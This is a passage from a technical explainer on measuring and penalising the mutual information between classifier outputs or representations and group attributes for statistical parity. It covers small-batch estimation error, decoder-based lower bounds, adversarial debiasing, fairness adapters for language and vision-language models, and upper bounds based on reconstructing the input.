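Training usually processes data in batches of perhaps a hundred or a few hundred people, and the penalty is computed from each batch alone. Even if a classifier satisfies parity exactly, the groups' rates in a batch differ by chance. Mutual information cannot be negative, so a chance difference in either direction raises the estimate above its true value of zero, and no underestimates offset this.

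The size of the error follows from the estimate's distribution under independence. At independence mutual information is at its minimum and its gradient vanishes, so the leading error depends on the squares of the random deviations, as *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* (2025) shows. Sums of squared normal deviations lead to a chi-squared distribution. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) proves a version for successive values in a sequence: if they are independent, 2N times the plug-in estimate tends to a chi-squared variable. For a table of groups and decisions, this variable has (|S| − 1)(|Y| − 1) degrees of freedom, where |S| is the number of groups and |Y| the number of possible decisions. Its mean equals its degrees of freedom, so

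average error ≈ (|S| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / 2N.

With two groups, a yes-or-no decision and a batch of 128, this is 1/256, or 0.004 nats. With eight groups it is 7/256, or 0.027 nats, so a classifier with perfect parity looks worse than the running example, which has a 20-point gap. In one such batch in twenty, the estimate exceeds 0.055 nats.

Monnier and colleagues' unpenalised classifier had only 0.0037 nats of mutual information on Adult. They avoided the problem by using all 33,916 training records as a single batch, which reduces the error to 0.0001 nats. Batches of 128 would also have contained too few members of the smallest groups. A group that makes up 2% of the data has two or three members in an average batch of that size and none in about one batch in thirteen, and the formula is only approximate with so few people.

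The error grows quickly with the number of categories. For separation, Xu gives the formula with an extra factor for the number of labels. In one of Xu's tests, a classifier predicts 20 occupations for people in nine groups, using about 2,500 records. The formula gives an error of 0.6 nats even if all the records form one batch. That figure is rough because the table has more cells than there are people, but it shows that a finite sum can be hard to estimate. For a larger version of the dataset, with 576,000 records, the formula gives an error of 0.003 nats.

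*How soft counts change the error.* Xu notes that the formula applies to hard counts and is only a reference for soft ones. For a yes-or-no prediction and scores that are independent of the group, the same calculation gives

average error ≈ (|S| − 1)/2N · Var(score) / [p(1 − p)],

where p is the average score. A hard decision behaves like a score that is always 0 or 1, for which the last factor is 1. Real scores vary less. If they average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is 0.16, and the error for eight groups and a batch of 128 falls from 0.027 to 0.004 nats. Early in training, when everyone's score is close to the average, there is hardly any error. It grows as the classifier becomes more confident.

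Because of this dependence on confidence, small batches push the classifier towards indecision, since the penalty falls when scores move closer together even if the groups are already treated alike. With a penalty weight of 1 and eight groups, this push is equivalent to at most 0.027 nats of cross-entropy. Gumbel-softmax samples have nearly the full error because they are nearly whole counts, but that error is roughly the same however confident the classifier is. They therefore make training noisier without the same push towards indecision.

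*Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the standard remedy, which is to subtract the expected error from the plug-in estimate. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) recommends a correction of this kind for tests of independence, especially with samples of up to about 200. The correction prevents false alarms in an audit, but it has no effect when the estimate is used as a training penalty, because subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. Larger batches help in training, as do running averages of the rates over several batches, which Incremona and colleagues mention as an option.

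The chi-squared distribution also gives a test for whether an observed difference could be due to chance. If an auditor finds the 60% and 40% rates of the running example among 100 applicants, 2N times the estimate is 4.03. The 5% critical value for two groups and two decisions is 3.84, so the result is barely significant.

### Scores and representations

A penalty on the full score requires more than selection rates. The mutual information between a continuous variable v and the group is

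I(v;s) = Σ P(s) ∫ p(v | s) ln [ p(v | s) / p(v) ] dv,

and the densities p(v | s) and p(v) are unknown. For a single score this is only an inconvenience. One can divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and count. Binning discards information, so the true value for the bins is never above that for the score. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use the fact that ever finer binnings approach the continuous value. Finer bins need more data, though. With ten bins, two groups and a batch of 128, the average sampling error is already 0.035 nats.

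Counting fails for a representation z because there are too many cells to fill. With 64 dimensions, splitting each in two produces about 2 × 10¹⁹ cells, nearly all of them empty. Estimating the densities directly is no easier, because the data needed for a given accuracy grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Zheng and Li make one of the densities known by design. Their network outputs a mean and a covariance for each person and draws z from the corresponding normal distribution, so p(z | x) has a formula. The density for a whole group does not, because it averages p(z | x) over the unknown distribution of x in that group. They approximate it with the people in the batch:

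p(z | s) ≈ (1/N_s) Σ p(z | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the N_s members of group s. They approximate p(z) in the same way from the whole batch. Each is a mixture of normal distributions, and the KL divergence between two such mixtures still has no closed form, because the logarithm of a sum does not separate into simpler terms. Zheng and Li therefore break the mixtures into matched pairs of single normal distributions, for which the divergence has a simple formula. The weighted total is an upper bound on the divergence between the mixtures, and they tighten it by adjusting the weights a few times before each gradient step.

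The result bounds the divergence between the approximate densities, not the true I(z;s). The approximation is poor when there are few examples per group. Zheng and Li found this on Twitter data, where the attribute was the identity of one of 22 users and z had 64 or 128 dimensions. A batch of 128 contains only about six examples per user. Most other methods train a decoder to guess s from z instead of approximating the densities.

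### Generated text

Text is discrete, so its mutual information with an attribute is again a finite sum, but the sum has too many terms to compute. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens.

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, replace the sum over texts with a comparison of next-token probabilities. Their starting point is the identity

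I(Y;B | C) = average of KL( p(Y | C,B) ‖ p(Y | C) ),

where Y is the model's response, C the task and B a stereotype, such as the idea that women lack technical competence. Another language model extracted 3,953 such stereotypes from two collections of gender-bias examples. Training then works as follows:

1. It takes a task and a neutral response to it.
2. At each position in that response, it computes the model's probabilities for the next token twice, once from the task alone and once with a relevant stereotype added to the prompt.
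3. It computes the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and averages over positions and stereotypes.
4. It adjusts a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, to reduce this average. Further loss terms keep the neutral response likely and draw the stereotype-prompted predictions towards those made with a fair version of the same idea.

The average differs from the mutual information in two ways. Acmite uses one fixed response, whereas an exact calculation would use the texts that the model writes when prompted with the stereotype. Acmite also uses the model's behaviour with no stereotype in the prompt as p(Y | C), which should be the mixture of the model's behaviour over all stereotypes.

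Lan and colleagues tested the adapter on three small open models. The CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet benchmarks measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. The ideal is 50%.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before and after | StereoSet, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1%, 55.6% | 67.5%, 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5%, 56.3% | 67.5%, 67.0% |
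| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4%, 59.4% | 70.7%, 68.1% |

The preference for stereotypes weakened but remained in every case. On Phi-4-mini, the average improvement over eight measures was 22.9% with the full method and 2.4% without the mutual-information term, although the CrowS-Pairs result was slightly better without it. Scores on general tests barely changed, except that Llama's score on mathematics problems fell from 84.2% to 80.9%. That fall is hard to explain, because the adapter switches on only for inputs that resemble a stereotype, and in the test on Phi-4-mini it did so for about 1% of science and mathematics questions.

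These results do not concern statistical parity, because B is a stereotype inserted into the prompt, not the sex of a person the model is judging. A model could ignore every inserted stereotype and still recommend men for interviews more often than women. To measure parity, one would record each recommendation as a yes-or-no decision and count the decisions by group. The mutual information could then be computed with the four-term sum.

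### Does the limit on certifying mutual information matter here?

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit that applies to every method of estimating mutual information from samples. Consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound which is correct with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, the theorem states that with probability at least 96% the returned value is no more than

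2 ln N + 5.

The proof relies on rare values. If no rare value occurs twice in a sample, the sample looks the same whether those values came from a pool of several times N² possibilities or from an unlimited one. The smaller pool has an entropy of roughly 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A procedure that must be right about the smaller pool therefore cannot report more than that pool's entropy. Certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related limit of ln N for lower bounds on the KL divergence.

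Neither limit matters for parity, because I(ŷ;s) and I(z;s) cannot exceed the entropy of s, which is at most 0.69 nats for two groups, 2.08 for eight and 6.93 for the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes. With 50 samples, the limit of 2 ln N + 5 is 12.8 nats, and an attribute would need more than 300,000 groups to reach it. The stricter limit of ln N is 4.9 nats for a batch of 128.

The theorem restricts only claims that dependence is large, whereas a developer who wants to certify fairness must show that it is small. A similar argument shows that a sample can't establish this either when the representation is rich. Suppose z takes a trillion equally likely values, each assigned once and for all to one of two groups by a coin toss. Then z determines the group, and I(z;s) is ln 2. In a sample of 10,000 people, almost certainly no value occurs twice, so the group labels look like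 independent coin tosses, exactly as they would if z revealed nothing about the group.

A procedure that uses only sampled pairs of z and s, and must be right for every distribution, can almost never give an upper bound below ln 2. A useful guarantee has to assume something more, such as a limit on what a decoder can learn or knowledge of the noise that the network adds to z. Bounding the mutual information between decisions and s needs no such assumption, because there are so few groups and outcomes that every cell in the table of decisions by group soon contains many people.

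## Lower bounds from a decoder that guesses the attribute

An attribute decoder predicts a person's group s from the classifier's output. The more probability it gives to the correct groups, the more information about them the output must contain, so the decoder's predictions give a lower bound on the mutual information. Training a decoder requires labelled examples but no density estimates, so developers use decoders for scores, representations and the hidden states of large models, where mutual information can't be estimated reliably by counting. But parity requires the mutual information to be small, and a lower bound can be near zero just because the decoder is poor.

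### The Barber-Agakov bound

Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, derived the bound in 2003 for communication over noisy channels. It starts from the mutual information written as an average over people:

I(ŷ;s) = H(s) + E[ln P(s | ŷ)],

where P(s | ŷ) is the true share of group s among people with output ŷ. For a score or a representation, this share is unknown. Let q(s | ŷ) be the probability that a decoder gives instead. Because ln P = ln q + ln(P/q), and averaging ln(P/q) gives a KL divergence,

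I(ŷ;s) = H(s) + E[ln q(s | ŷ)] + E[KL( P(s | ŷ) ‖ q(s | ŷ) )].

The last term is never negative, so for any decoder

I(ŷ;s) ≥ H(s) + E[ln q(s | ŷ)].

The shortfall is the average divergence between the true shares and the decoder's probabilities, and it is zero only when they agree. The same bound holds for a representation, with z in place of ŷ.

H(s) depends only on the group sizes, so the best decoder is the one with the highest average ln q(s | ŷ), which is the same as the lowest cross-entropy in predicting s. The decoder is an ordinary classifier that takes the first model's output as its input and is trained with s as the label.

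In the running example, 60% of invited applicants belong to group A and 60% of rejected applicants to group B. The table compares decoders that give different probabilities to the likelier group:

| Probability given to the likelier group | Average log-probability | Lower bound (nats) | Shortfall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | −0.673 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.696 | −0.002 | 0.023 |
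| 0.9 | −0.984 | −0.291 | 0.311 |

The decoders at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 all predict the same group and are all right 60% of the time. They differ only in confidence, and an overconfident decoder can give a negative bound, which is valid but useless because mutual information is never negative.

The inequality holds for averages over the population. If a decoder memorises the group frequencies for each decision and is scored on the same people, it reproduces the plug-in estimate, which tends to be too high in small batches. Auditors should therefore compute the bound on people who were not in the decoder's training data.

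### Why lowering the bound can fail

Barber and Agakov wanted to transmit as much information as possible. Their algorithm alternates between improving the decoder and improving the encoder, and both steps raise the same bound. If the bound reaches 1 nat, the mutual information is at least 1 nat. In training for parity, the decoder's updates still raise the bound, but the classifier's updates lower it. Even if the bound falls to zero, the mutual information could be any size.

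Suppose the decoder in the running example stays fixed at 0.6 while the classifier changes. If the classifier swaps the groups' rates, inviting 40% of group A and 60% of group B, the decoder is right only 40% of the time. The bound becomes

0.693 + 0.4 ln 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.061.

The penalty has fallen by 0.081 nats, but the true mutual information is still 0.020. The only change is that group A now has the lower rate.

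For this decoder the bound is a straight line,

−0.020 + 0.203 × (rate for A − rate for B),

which keeps falling after the rates become equal. It is lowest, at −0.22, when the classifier rejects everyone in group A and invites everyone in group B. The mutual information is then ln 2, the highest possible value.

Close to the starting point, the line still approximates the true mutual information well. The decoder is optimal for the 60/40 rates, so the line has the same value and slope as the mutual information there. A small change in the classifier that lowers the bound therefore lowers the mutual information too, but the decoder then needs retraining before the next change.

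### The game between classifier and decoder

The usual answer is to penalise the bound from the best decoder available at each moment:

minimise over classifiers: L + λ · max over q of { H(s) + E[ln q(s | ŷ)] }.

If the maximisation is complete, the expression in braces equals I(ŷ;s), and this is exactly the original penalised objective. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, prove this equality for any number of groups. Training approximates the maximum by alternating between the two models:

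1. Compute the classifier's outputs for a batch of people.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and update the decoder, once or several times, to predict s better.
3. Hold the decoder fixed and update the classifier to lower L + λ · E[ln q(s | ŷ)]. This improves its predictions of y while making the decoder's predictions of s worse.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Suppose the classifier's first updates change the rates from 60% and 40% to 55% and 45%. The true mutual information falls from 0.020 to 0.005 nats, but the old decoder gives a bound of almost zero, although a gap of 10 percentage points remains. Retraining moves the decoder's probability from 0.6 to 0.55, which makes the bound exact again and halves the slope of the penalty. At parity the best decoder gives 0.5 whatever the decision, so the slope is zero.

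If the decoder lags behind, the classifier can overshoot parity and create the reverse disparity. The decoder eventually learns the new pattern, and the rates swing back. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes a variant, MaxEnt-ARL, that trains the representation to make the decoder as uncertain as possible about the group, rather than wrong. This removes the reward for overshooting, but a weak decoder may be uncertain even when the group can be recovered from the representation.

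### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, arrived at the same game from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained on opposing objectives. They call the decoder an adversary. Its loss is the cross-entropy −E[ln q(s | ŷ)], so H(s) minus that loss is the Barber-Agakov bound, and raising the loss lowers the bound. They prove that the predictions satisfy parity if the best possible adversary has a loss of H(s). In that case the highest lower bound is zero, and so is the mutual information.

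Zhang and colleagues separately prove that training leads to this point if it converges. Their proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's parameters and concave in the classifier's, and they acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet this assumption.

A small synthetic test shows how the method can reach parity. Each person belongs to group 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives the group r and a measurement u, which is on average one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression computed its score from about 0.7u + 0.7r. With the adversary, it used 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. This second score depends only on u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups, so the model had learned to subtract the group difference from the measurement. Deleting r from the inputs would have left the group difference in u.

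The adversary receives the score because the thresholded decision has no gradient. Its functional form then determines which differences between groups it can detect. In an earlier example, everyone in group A scored 0.5, while half of group B scored 0.2 and half 0.8. A logistic decoder, whose output can only rise or fall with the score, gives a bound of zero there, although the mutual information is ln 2. In their experiment on the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary sharpen scores towards 0 or 1 so that it could also respond to differences between decisions.

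That experiment aimed for equal error rates for men and women, not equal selection rates, so the adversary also needed the true label as input. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates became nearly equal. The published prediction counts imply that the parity gap fell only from 17 to 10 percentage points. A larger share of men than women in the data have high incomes, so equal error rates do not produce equal selection rates.

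Zhang and colleagues describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", since poor settings make it diverge quickly. On the Adult dataset, they had to increase the penalty weight gradually while reducing the classifier's step size. Before applying the penalty in the classifier's update, they also remove any part of the ordinary loss's gradient that would help the adversary. Roh and colleagues left out this correction because it made their training less stable.

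Hwang (2021), in *Fair classification using mutual information and kernel density estimation*, presents a classifier based on mutual information as a theoretical interpretation of these adversarial methods. The thesis also includes a classifier that needs no adversary, which Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, describe in detail. They estimate each group's selection rate directly, by replacing the threshold with a smooth step:

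P̂(ŷ = 1 | s) = average over group s of Φ( (score − threshold) / h ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and h sets the width of the step. The penalty is then the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate.

The smooth step can detect a disparity that soft counts miss. In the earlier table of scores, both groups averaged 0.50, but their invitation rates were 60% and 40%. With h = 0.1, the value used in the synthetic experiment, the smooth step gives rates of 53% and 41%. A narrower step gives rates closer to the true ones, but fewer people are then close enough to the threshold to contribute to the gradient. On synthetic data, Cho and colleagues found that their results varied less between training runs than those of Zhang and colleagues' method. For binary decisions and a few groups, a decoder is therefore unnecessary and makes training less stable.

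### Turning the lower bound into an upper bound

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, show what a nearly optimal decoder can guarantee. If the divergence between the true group probabilities and the decoder's is at most ℓ, then

I(z;s) ≤ H(s) + E[ln q(s | z)] + ℓ.

This follows from the identity above, where the shortfall is now at most ℓ. Finding ℓ is difficult because it depends on the true probabilities P(s | z), and the decoder is needed because those are unknown.

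The allowance also has to be very small. By Pinsker's inequality, a decoder whose probabilities for two groups are wrong by 10 percentage points has a divergence of at least 0.02 nats, as much as the mutual information in the running example. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 between equally large groups requires a right-hand side of at most 0.005 nats. Even if the decoder's own bound were zero, its probabilities would have to be within about 5 percentage points of the true ones.

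In training, Song and colleagues set a limit on the decoder's estimate and let the algorithm raise the penalty weight whenever the estimate exceeds it. They also use a second bound, which needs no attribute decoder. To see how much the decoder's training matters, they varied the number of decoder updates for each update of the representation:

| Decoder updates | I(z;s) on Adult, limit 0.10 | I(z;s) on patient records, limit 0.30 |
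|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

They computed the final values by density estimation on low-dimensional representations, without relying on the decoder, and concluded that the number of updates made little difference. All the values fall within the limits, but the limits are loose. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so even 0.06 nats allows a parity gap of 0.37.

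### MINE and InfoNCE

The mutual information neural estimator, MINE, trains a network T that assigns a number to each pair of representation and group:

I(z;s) ≥ E[T(z,s)] − ln E′[exp T(z,s)].

The first average is over real pairs, and the second, E′, is over pairs that combine one person's representation with another person's group. If T is ln[q(s | z)/P(s)] for some decoder q, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the Barber-Agakov bound. MINE allows other choices of T, but with only a few groups the best decoder already gives the exact mutual information.

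Estimating the logarithm of an average from small batches introduces a separate error. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) uses MINE to measure how much information its representations contain about the attribute. It applies a moving-average correction and averages the last 100 iterations.

InfoNCE compares each real pair with the mismatched pairs in the same batch. Its value cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, but this limit is too high to matter when there are only a few groups. When used as a training penalty, either estimator must be retrained repeatedly, as a decoder must. Kang and colleagues keep the decoder and add a density-ratio term to correct for its error.

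### Recovering the attribute after training

If the decoder performs no better than chance at the end of training, either the representation no longer contains the group information or this decoder has failed to find it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked which was the case by training a new decoder on the finished representation.

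They trained neural networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to recover the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location. Each task used about 160,000 training tweets with equally large groups, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. When predicting race in the sentiment task, the adversary ended at 49.0%. A new decoder with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. New decoders recovered every attribute:

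| Main task and attribute | New decoder, no adversary in training | New decoder, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Each of these accuracies implies a parity gap when the decoder is treated as a classifier. For two equal groups, an accuracy of 56% gives a gap of 0.12, and 63.1% gives a gap of 0.26. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, race recovery in the sentiment task rose to 59.7%, almost the same as in the running example. The sentiment predictions might still satisfy parity, because the main classifier does not have to use the information that the new decoder found.

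A likely explanation is that the adversary had to learn from a representation that kept changing as the encoder was trained against it, while the new decoder was trained on a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg found little evidence that overfitting was the cause, because new decoders could also recover the attributes from the original training tweets. They found that tweets whose race label was consistently recoverable contained rarer words, which may have received too few updates during training.

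Stronger adversaries gave uneven results. In the sentiment task, five adversaries reduced race recovery to 54.8% and two reduced it to 57.4%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. When Elazar and Goldberg unbalanced the data so that race correlated with sentiment, a standard adversary reduced race recovery from 73.5% to 60.6%. Larger adversaries reduced it less, to between 64% and 69%, while five together reduced it to 58.6%.

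A new decoder of a different kind can extract still more information about the attribute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to a family of decoders, as the most that any member of the family can extract. In its fairness experiments, a decoder from one family predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 0.857 from features trained against another family. It ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each family usually recovered least from features trained against that same family.

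The failures that Luo and colleagues found in earlier methods are another reason to audit a representation by training several kinds of new decoder on the fixed representation and testing them on new people. Even if none of the decoders can recover the group, the representation may still contain information about it.

### FairLLaVA: a decoder on hidden states

Developers now apply attribute decoders to much larger models. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, use them to fine-tune a vision-language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The model combines an image encoder with a language model of 7 billion parameters. Both stay frozen, and training changes only small adapters in the language model and the layer that passes image features to it. For each batch, training does the following:

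1. It runs the images through the model and averages the hidden states of a middle layer into one vector h per image.
2. It updates small decoders, one each for race, age group and sex, to predict the patient's attributes from h. This step leaves the rest of the model unchanged.
3. It freezes the decoders and updates the adapters and the image layer, both to write better reports and to reduce the penalty.

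For each attribute, the penalty is

E[ln q(s | h)] − E′[ln q(s | h′)],

where h′ comes from a different patient in the batch. The first term is the one in the Barber-Agakov bound. The second replaces H(s) with the decoder's performance on mismatched pairs.

Bhosale and colleagues call this penalty a surrogate for an upper bound on the mutual information. With the best decoder it is an upper bound, and in the running example it gives 0.041 nats, twice the true value. With a constant decoder it gives zero, which is too low. If the decoder stays at 0.6 while the groups' rates swap, the penalty falls to −0.041. Unlike the Barber-Agakov bound, it is zero at exact parity whatever the decoder, but it keeps falling as the rates move past parity unless the decoder is retrained.

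The model was trained on about 400,000 X-ray images from the MIMIC-CXR collection. The comparison below is with LLaVA-Rad, an existing model for radiology reports. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings in a generated report match those in the reference report, and GREEN uses a language model to assess clinically significant errors. Higher scores are better on both. Each gap is the difference in points between the best-served and worst-served groups.

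| Measure and model | Overall score | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1, LLaVA-Rad | 29.8 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| RadGraph-F1, FairLLaVA | 28.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| GREEN, FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

Most gaps shrank with a small loss in overall quality, but the racial gap in GREEN widened. On PadChest, another X-ray collection, the changes were much smaller. The age gap fell from 3.9 to 3.5 points in RadGraph-F1 and from 31.5 to 30.5 in GREEN. These gaps are in the quality of reports, not the rates of a decision, so they do not measure statistical parity. They also do not measure how well a new decoder could recover a patient's race from the hidden states.

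Bhosale and colleagues also compared a jointly trained decoder with one trained beforehand and then frozen, using age as the only attribute. Joint training gave an overall GREEN score of 34.1, against 33.1 for the frozen decoder, and did better on their combined measures of quality and fairness. A separate adversarial baseline with a pretrained classifier scored only 9.4, which they attribute to the removal of clinically useful features along with the demographic ones. A fixed decoder's penalty may also contribute because it is linear, so it rewards further changes to the hidden states even after the original group difference has gone.

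*FairEnc* (2026), a vision-language model for detecting glaucoma, similarly trains its image features against a shared network with a separate output for each sensitive attribute. Separate decoders can miss combinations of attributes, just as separate audits miss fairness gerrymandering. A decoder for the joint attribute would detect them. For the groups in FairLLaVA's chest X-ray data, it would need 30 outputs, one for each combination of five racial categories, three age groups and two sexes.

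## Upper bounds and reconstruction of the input

An upper bound is the natural quantity to minimise in training for parity, because the mutual information cannot exceed it. If a valid bound on I(z;s) falls to 0.005 nats, no classifier built on z can have a parity gap above 0.1 between two equally large groups. However, most upper bounds are loose because they also measure something other than dependence on the group, and minimising them can remove useful information from the model.

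An attribute decoder gives no such assurance. Gupta and colleagues examined representations from adversarial methods and found that, even where a new classifier could not predict the group from z, a model no more complex than the original adversary could do so very easily once they rescaled each component of z to a standard mean and variance.

Upper bounds also simplify training. An attribute decoder is trained against the classifier, but with most upper bounds a better auxiliary model lowers the bound, so all the models can minimise the same objective together.

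### Reference distributions

Mutual information is the average divergence between each group's predictions and the overall predictions. Replacing the overall distribution with any chosen distribution r gives

E[KL( P(ŷ | s) ‖ r(ŷ) )] = I(ŷ;s) + KL( P(ŷ) ‖ r(ŷ) ).

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound. The bound is exact when r matches the overall rates. In the running example the classifier invites half of all applicants, so r = 50/50 gives the true mutual information, 0.020 nats. With r = 30/70 the bound is 0.107 nats, which is 0.087 too high.

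A badly chosen r also changes what training does. With r = 30/70, the penalty is zero only if both groups have an invitation rate of 30%. Group B's rate is 40%, so the penalty pushes it down, although group B already receives fewer invitations than group A. With r = 50/50, the penalty pushes group B's rate up.

For decisions, the overall rate is easy to count, so it needs no substitute. A reference distribution r is more useful for representations, where both p(z) and p(z | s) are unknown, but it replaces only p(z). The encoder, the part of the network that produces z, draws z from a normal distribution for each person, as in Zheng and Li's method, so only the distribution for a single person has a known formula.

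Song and colleagues therefore bound the information that z carries about the input and the group together. By the chain rule,

I(z;x,s) = I(z;s) + I(z;x | s),

so I(z;s) cannot exceed I(z;x,s). Applying a reference distribution to this larger quantity gives

I(z;s) ≤ E[KL( p(z | x,s) ‖ r(z) )].

If r is a standard normal distribution, each dimension of z with mean μ and variance σ² contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The calculation needs no extra network.

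The slack in the bound is I(z;x | s) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)). A better r reduces the second term, but the first is all the information z contains about differences between people in the same group, including their qualifications. If the bound is 0.005 nats, z contains at most 0.005 nats of information about anything, so for a label that is positive half the time, no classifier using z could be right more than about 55% of the time.

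The same happens if the decision itself takes the place of z in the running example. If the classifier has no randomness, an applicant's data fully determine the decision, and the bound is the decision's whole entropy, 0.693 nats, although the decision reveals only 0.020 nats about the group. Song and colleagues recommend this bound when a guarantee matters more than the usefulness of the representation. The user can drop either the limit on this bound or the limit on the attribute decoder's estimate.

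Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, discuss a leave-one-out version that reduces the slack from r by using the average of the other people's distributions in the batch as the reference. They found it accurate in simulations but numerically unstable when they minimised it, and in one experiment the training loss did not fall.

Gronowski, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures*, replace the KL divergence with a family that has an adjustable order α:

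D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(v)^α Q(v)^(1−α).

This Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α grows. Orders above 1 therefore give looser upper bounds, while orders below 1 can fall short of the mutual information. In the running example with r = 50/50, α = 2 gives 0.039 nats and α = 0.5 gives 0.010, half the true mutual information. For orders below 1, Gronowski and colleagues switch to a related cross-entropy, which is still an upper bound if the encoder adds enough noise. For normal distributions, this requires the geometric mean of the variances to be at least 0.059. They consider this condition met because z has 64 dimensions, but adding dimensions does not raise the geometric mean.

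### Why the encoder needs noise

Bounds that include I(z;x) work only with a noisy encoder. In the formula for normal distributions, −ln σ² grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues explain in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* that a deterministic encoder which never maps two inputs to the same z has infinite I(z;x) when x is continuous. They conclude that I(z;s) is infinite too, but it cannot exceed the entropy of s, which is finite for a group label. Such an encoder still preserves all the group information in x whatever its parameters, so no penalty could train it to remove any.

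Cerrato and colleagues introduce randomness with binary neurons, each of which outputs 1 with a probability set by the network and 0 otherwise. The mutual information between one such neuron and the group can be computed as a short sum. They add these values over the layer and present the total as an upper bound on the mutual information between the whole layer and the group.

The total is not always an upper bound. Suppose half of each group passes a test. One neuron outputs 1 for everyone who passed, and another outputs 1 for members of group A who passed and members of group B who failed. Each neuron outputs 1 for half of each group, so the total is zero, but the two outputs together identify everyone's group. This is the same pattern as fairness gerrymandering, with neurons in place of attributes. The proof assumes that a quantity called informativeness cannot be negative, but in this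 example it is negative. The bound holds if the neurons are independent of one another within each group.

### Reconstructing the input

The bound through I(z;x,s) suppresses useful information because it includes I(z;x | s). Subtracting this term would solve the problem. The chain rule gives two expansions of I(z;x,s):

I(z;x) + I(z;s | x) = I(z;s) + I(z;x | s).

If the encoder computes z from x and random noise alone, the group says nothing more about z once x is known. Then I(z;s | x) is zero, and

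I(z;s) = I(z;x) − I(z;x | s).

The group label may be one of the fields in x. The identity can fail only if s reaches z by some other route.

For example, suppose x consists of a pass or fail in a test and the group label, with two equal groups and a 50% pass rate in each:

| What z stores | I(z;x) | I(z;x given s) | Difference, I(z;s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result and group | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
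| Test result only | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Group only | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first column of numbers is the best value that Song and colleagues' bound can give. This value is the same for a representation that stores only the test result and one that stores only the group, but the difference between the two columns distinguishes them. In the running example, the decision carries 0.693 nats about the input overall and 0.673 nats within groups. The difference is 0.020 nats, which is the correct value.

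Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, turn this identity into a penalty. To bound I(z;s) from above, they need an upper bound on I(z;x) and a lower bound on I(z;x | s). The upper bound is a divergence from a reference distribution, as before. For the lower bound they write I(z;x | s) = H(x | s) − H(x | z,s) and train an input decoder q(x | z,s) to reconstruct the input from the representation and the group. Its cross-entropy is never below H(x | z,s), so

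I(z;s) ≤ E[KL( p(z | x) ‖ r(z) )] − E[ln q(x | z,s)] − H(x | s).

The three terms are a compression cost, a reconstruction error and a constant that depends only on the data. For each batch, training does the following:

1. The encoder produces a mean and a variance for each person and draws z.
2. A predictor estimates the label y from z, and the input decoder reconstructs x from z and s.
3. All three networks are updated together to lower the prediction loss plus λ times the sum of compression cost and reconstruction error.

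The finished classifier needs only the encoder and the predictor, so it can run without s.

### Why the input decoder receives the group

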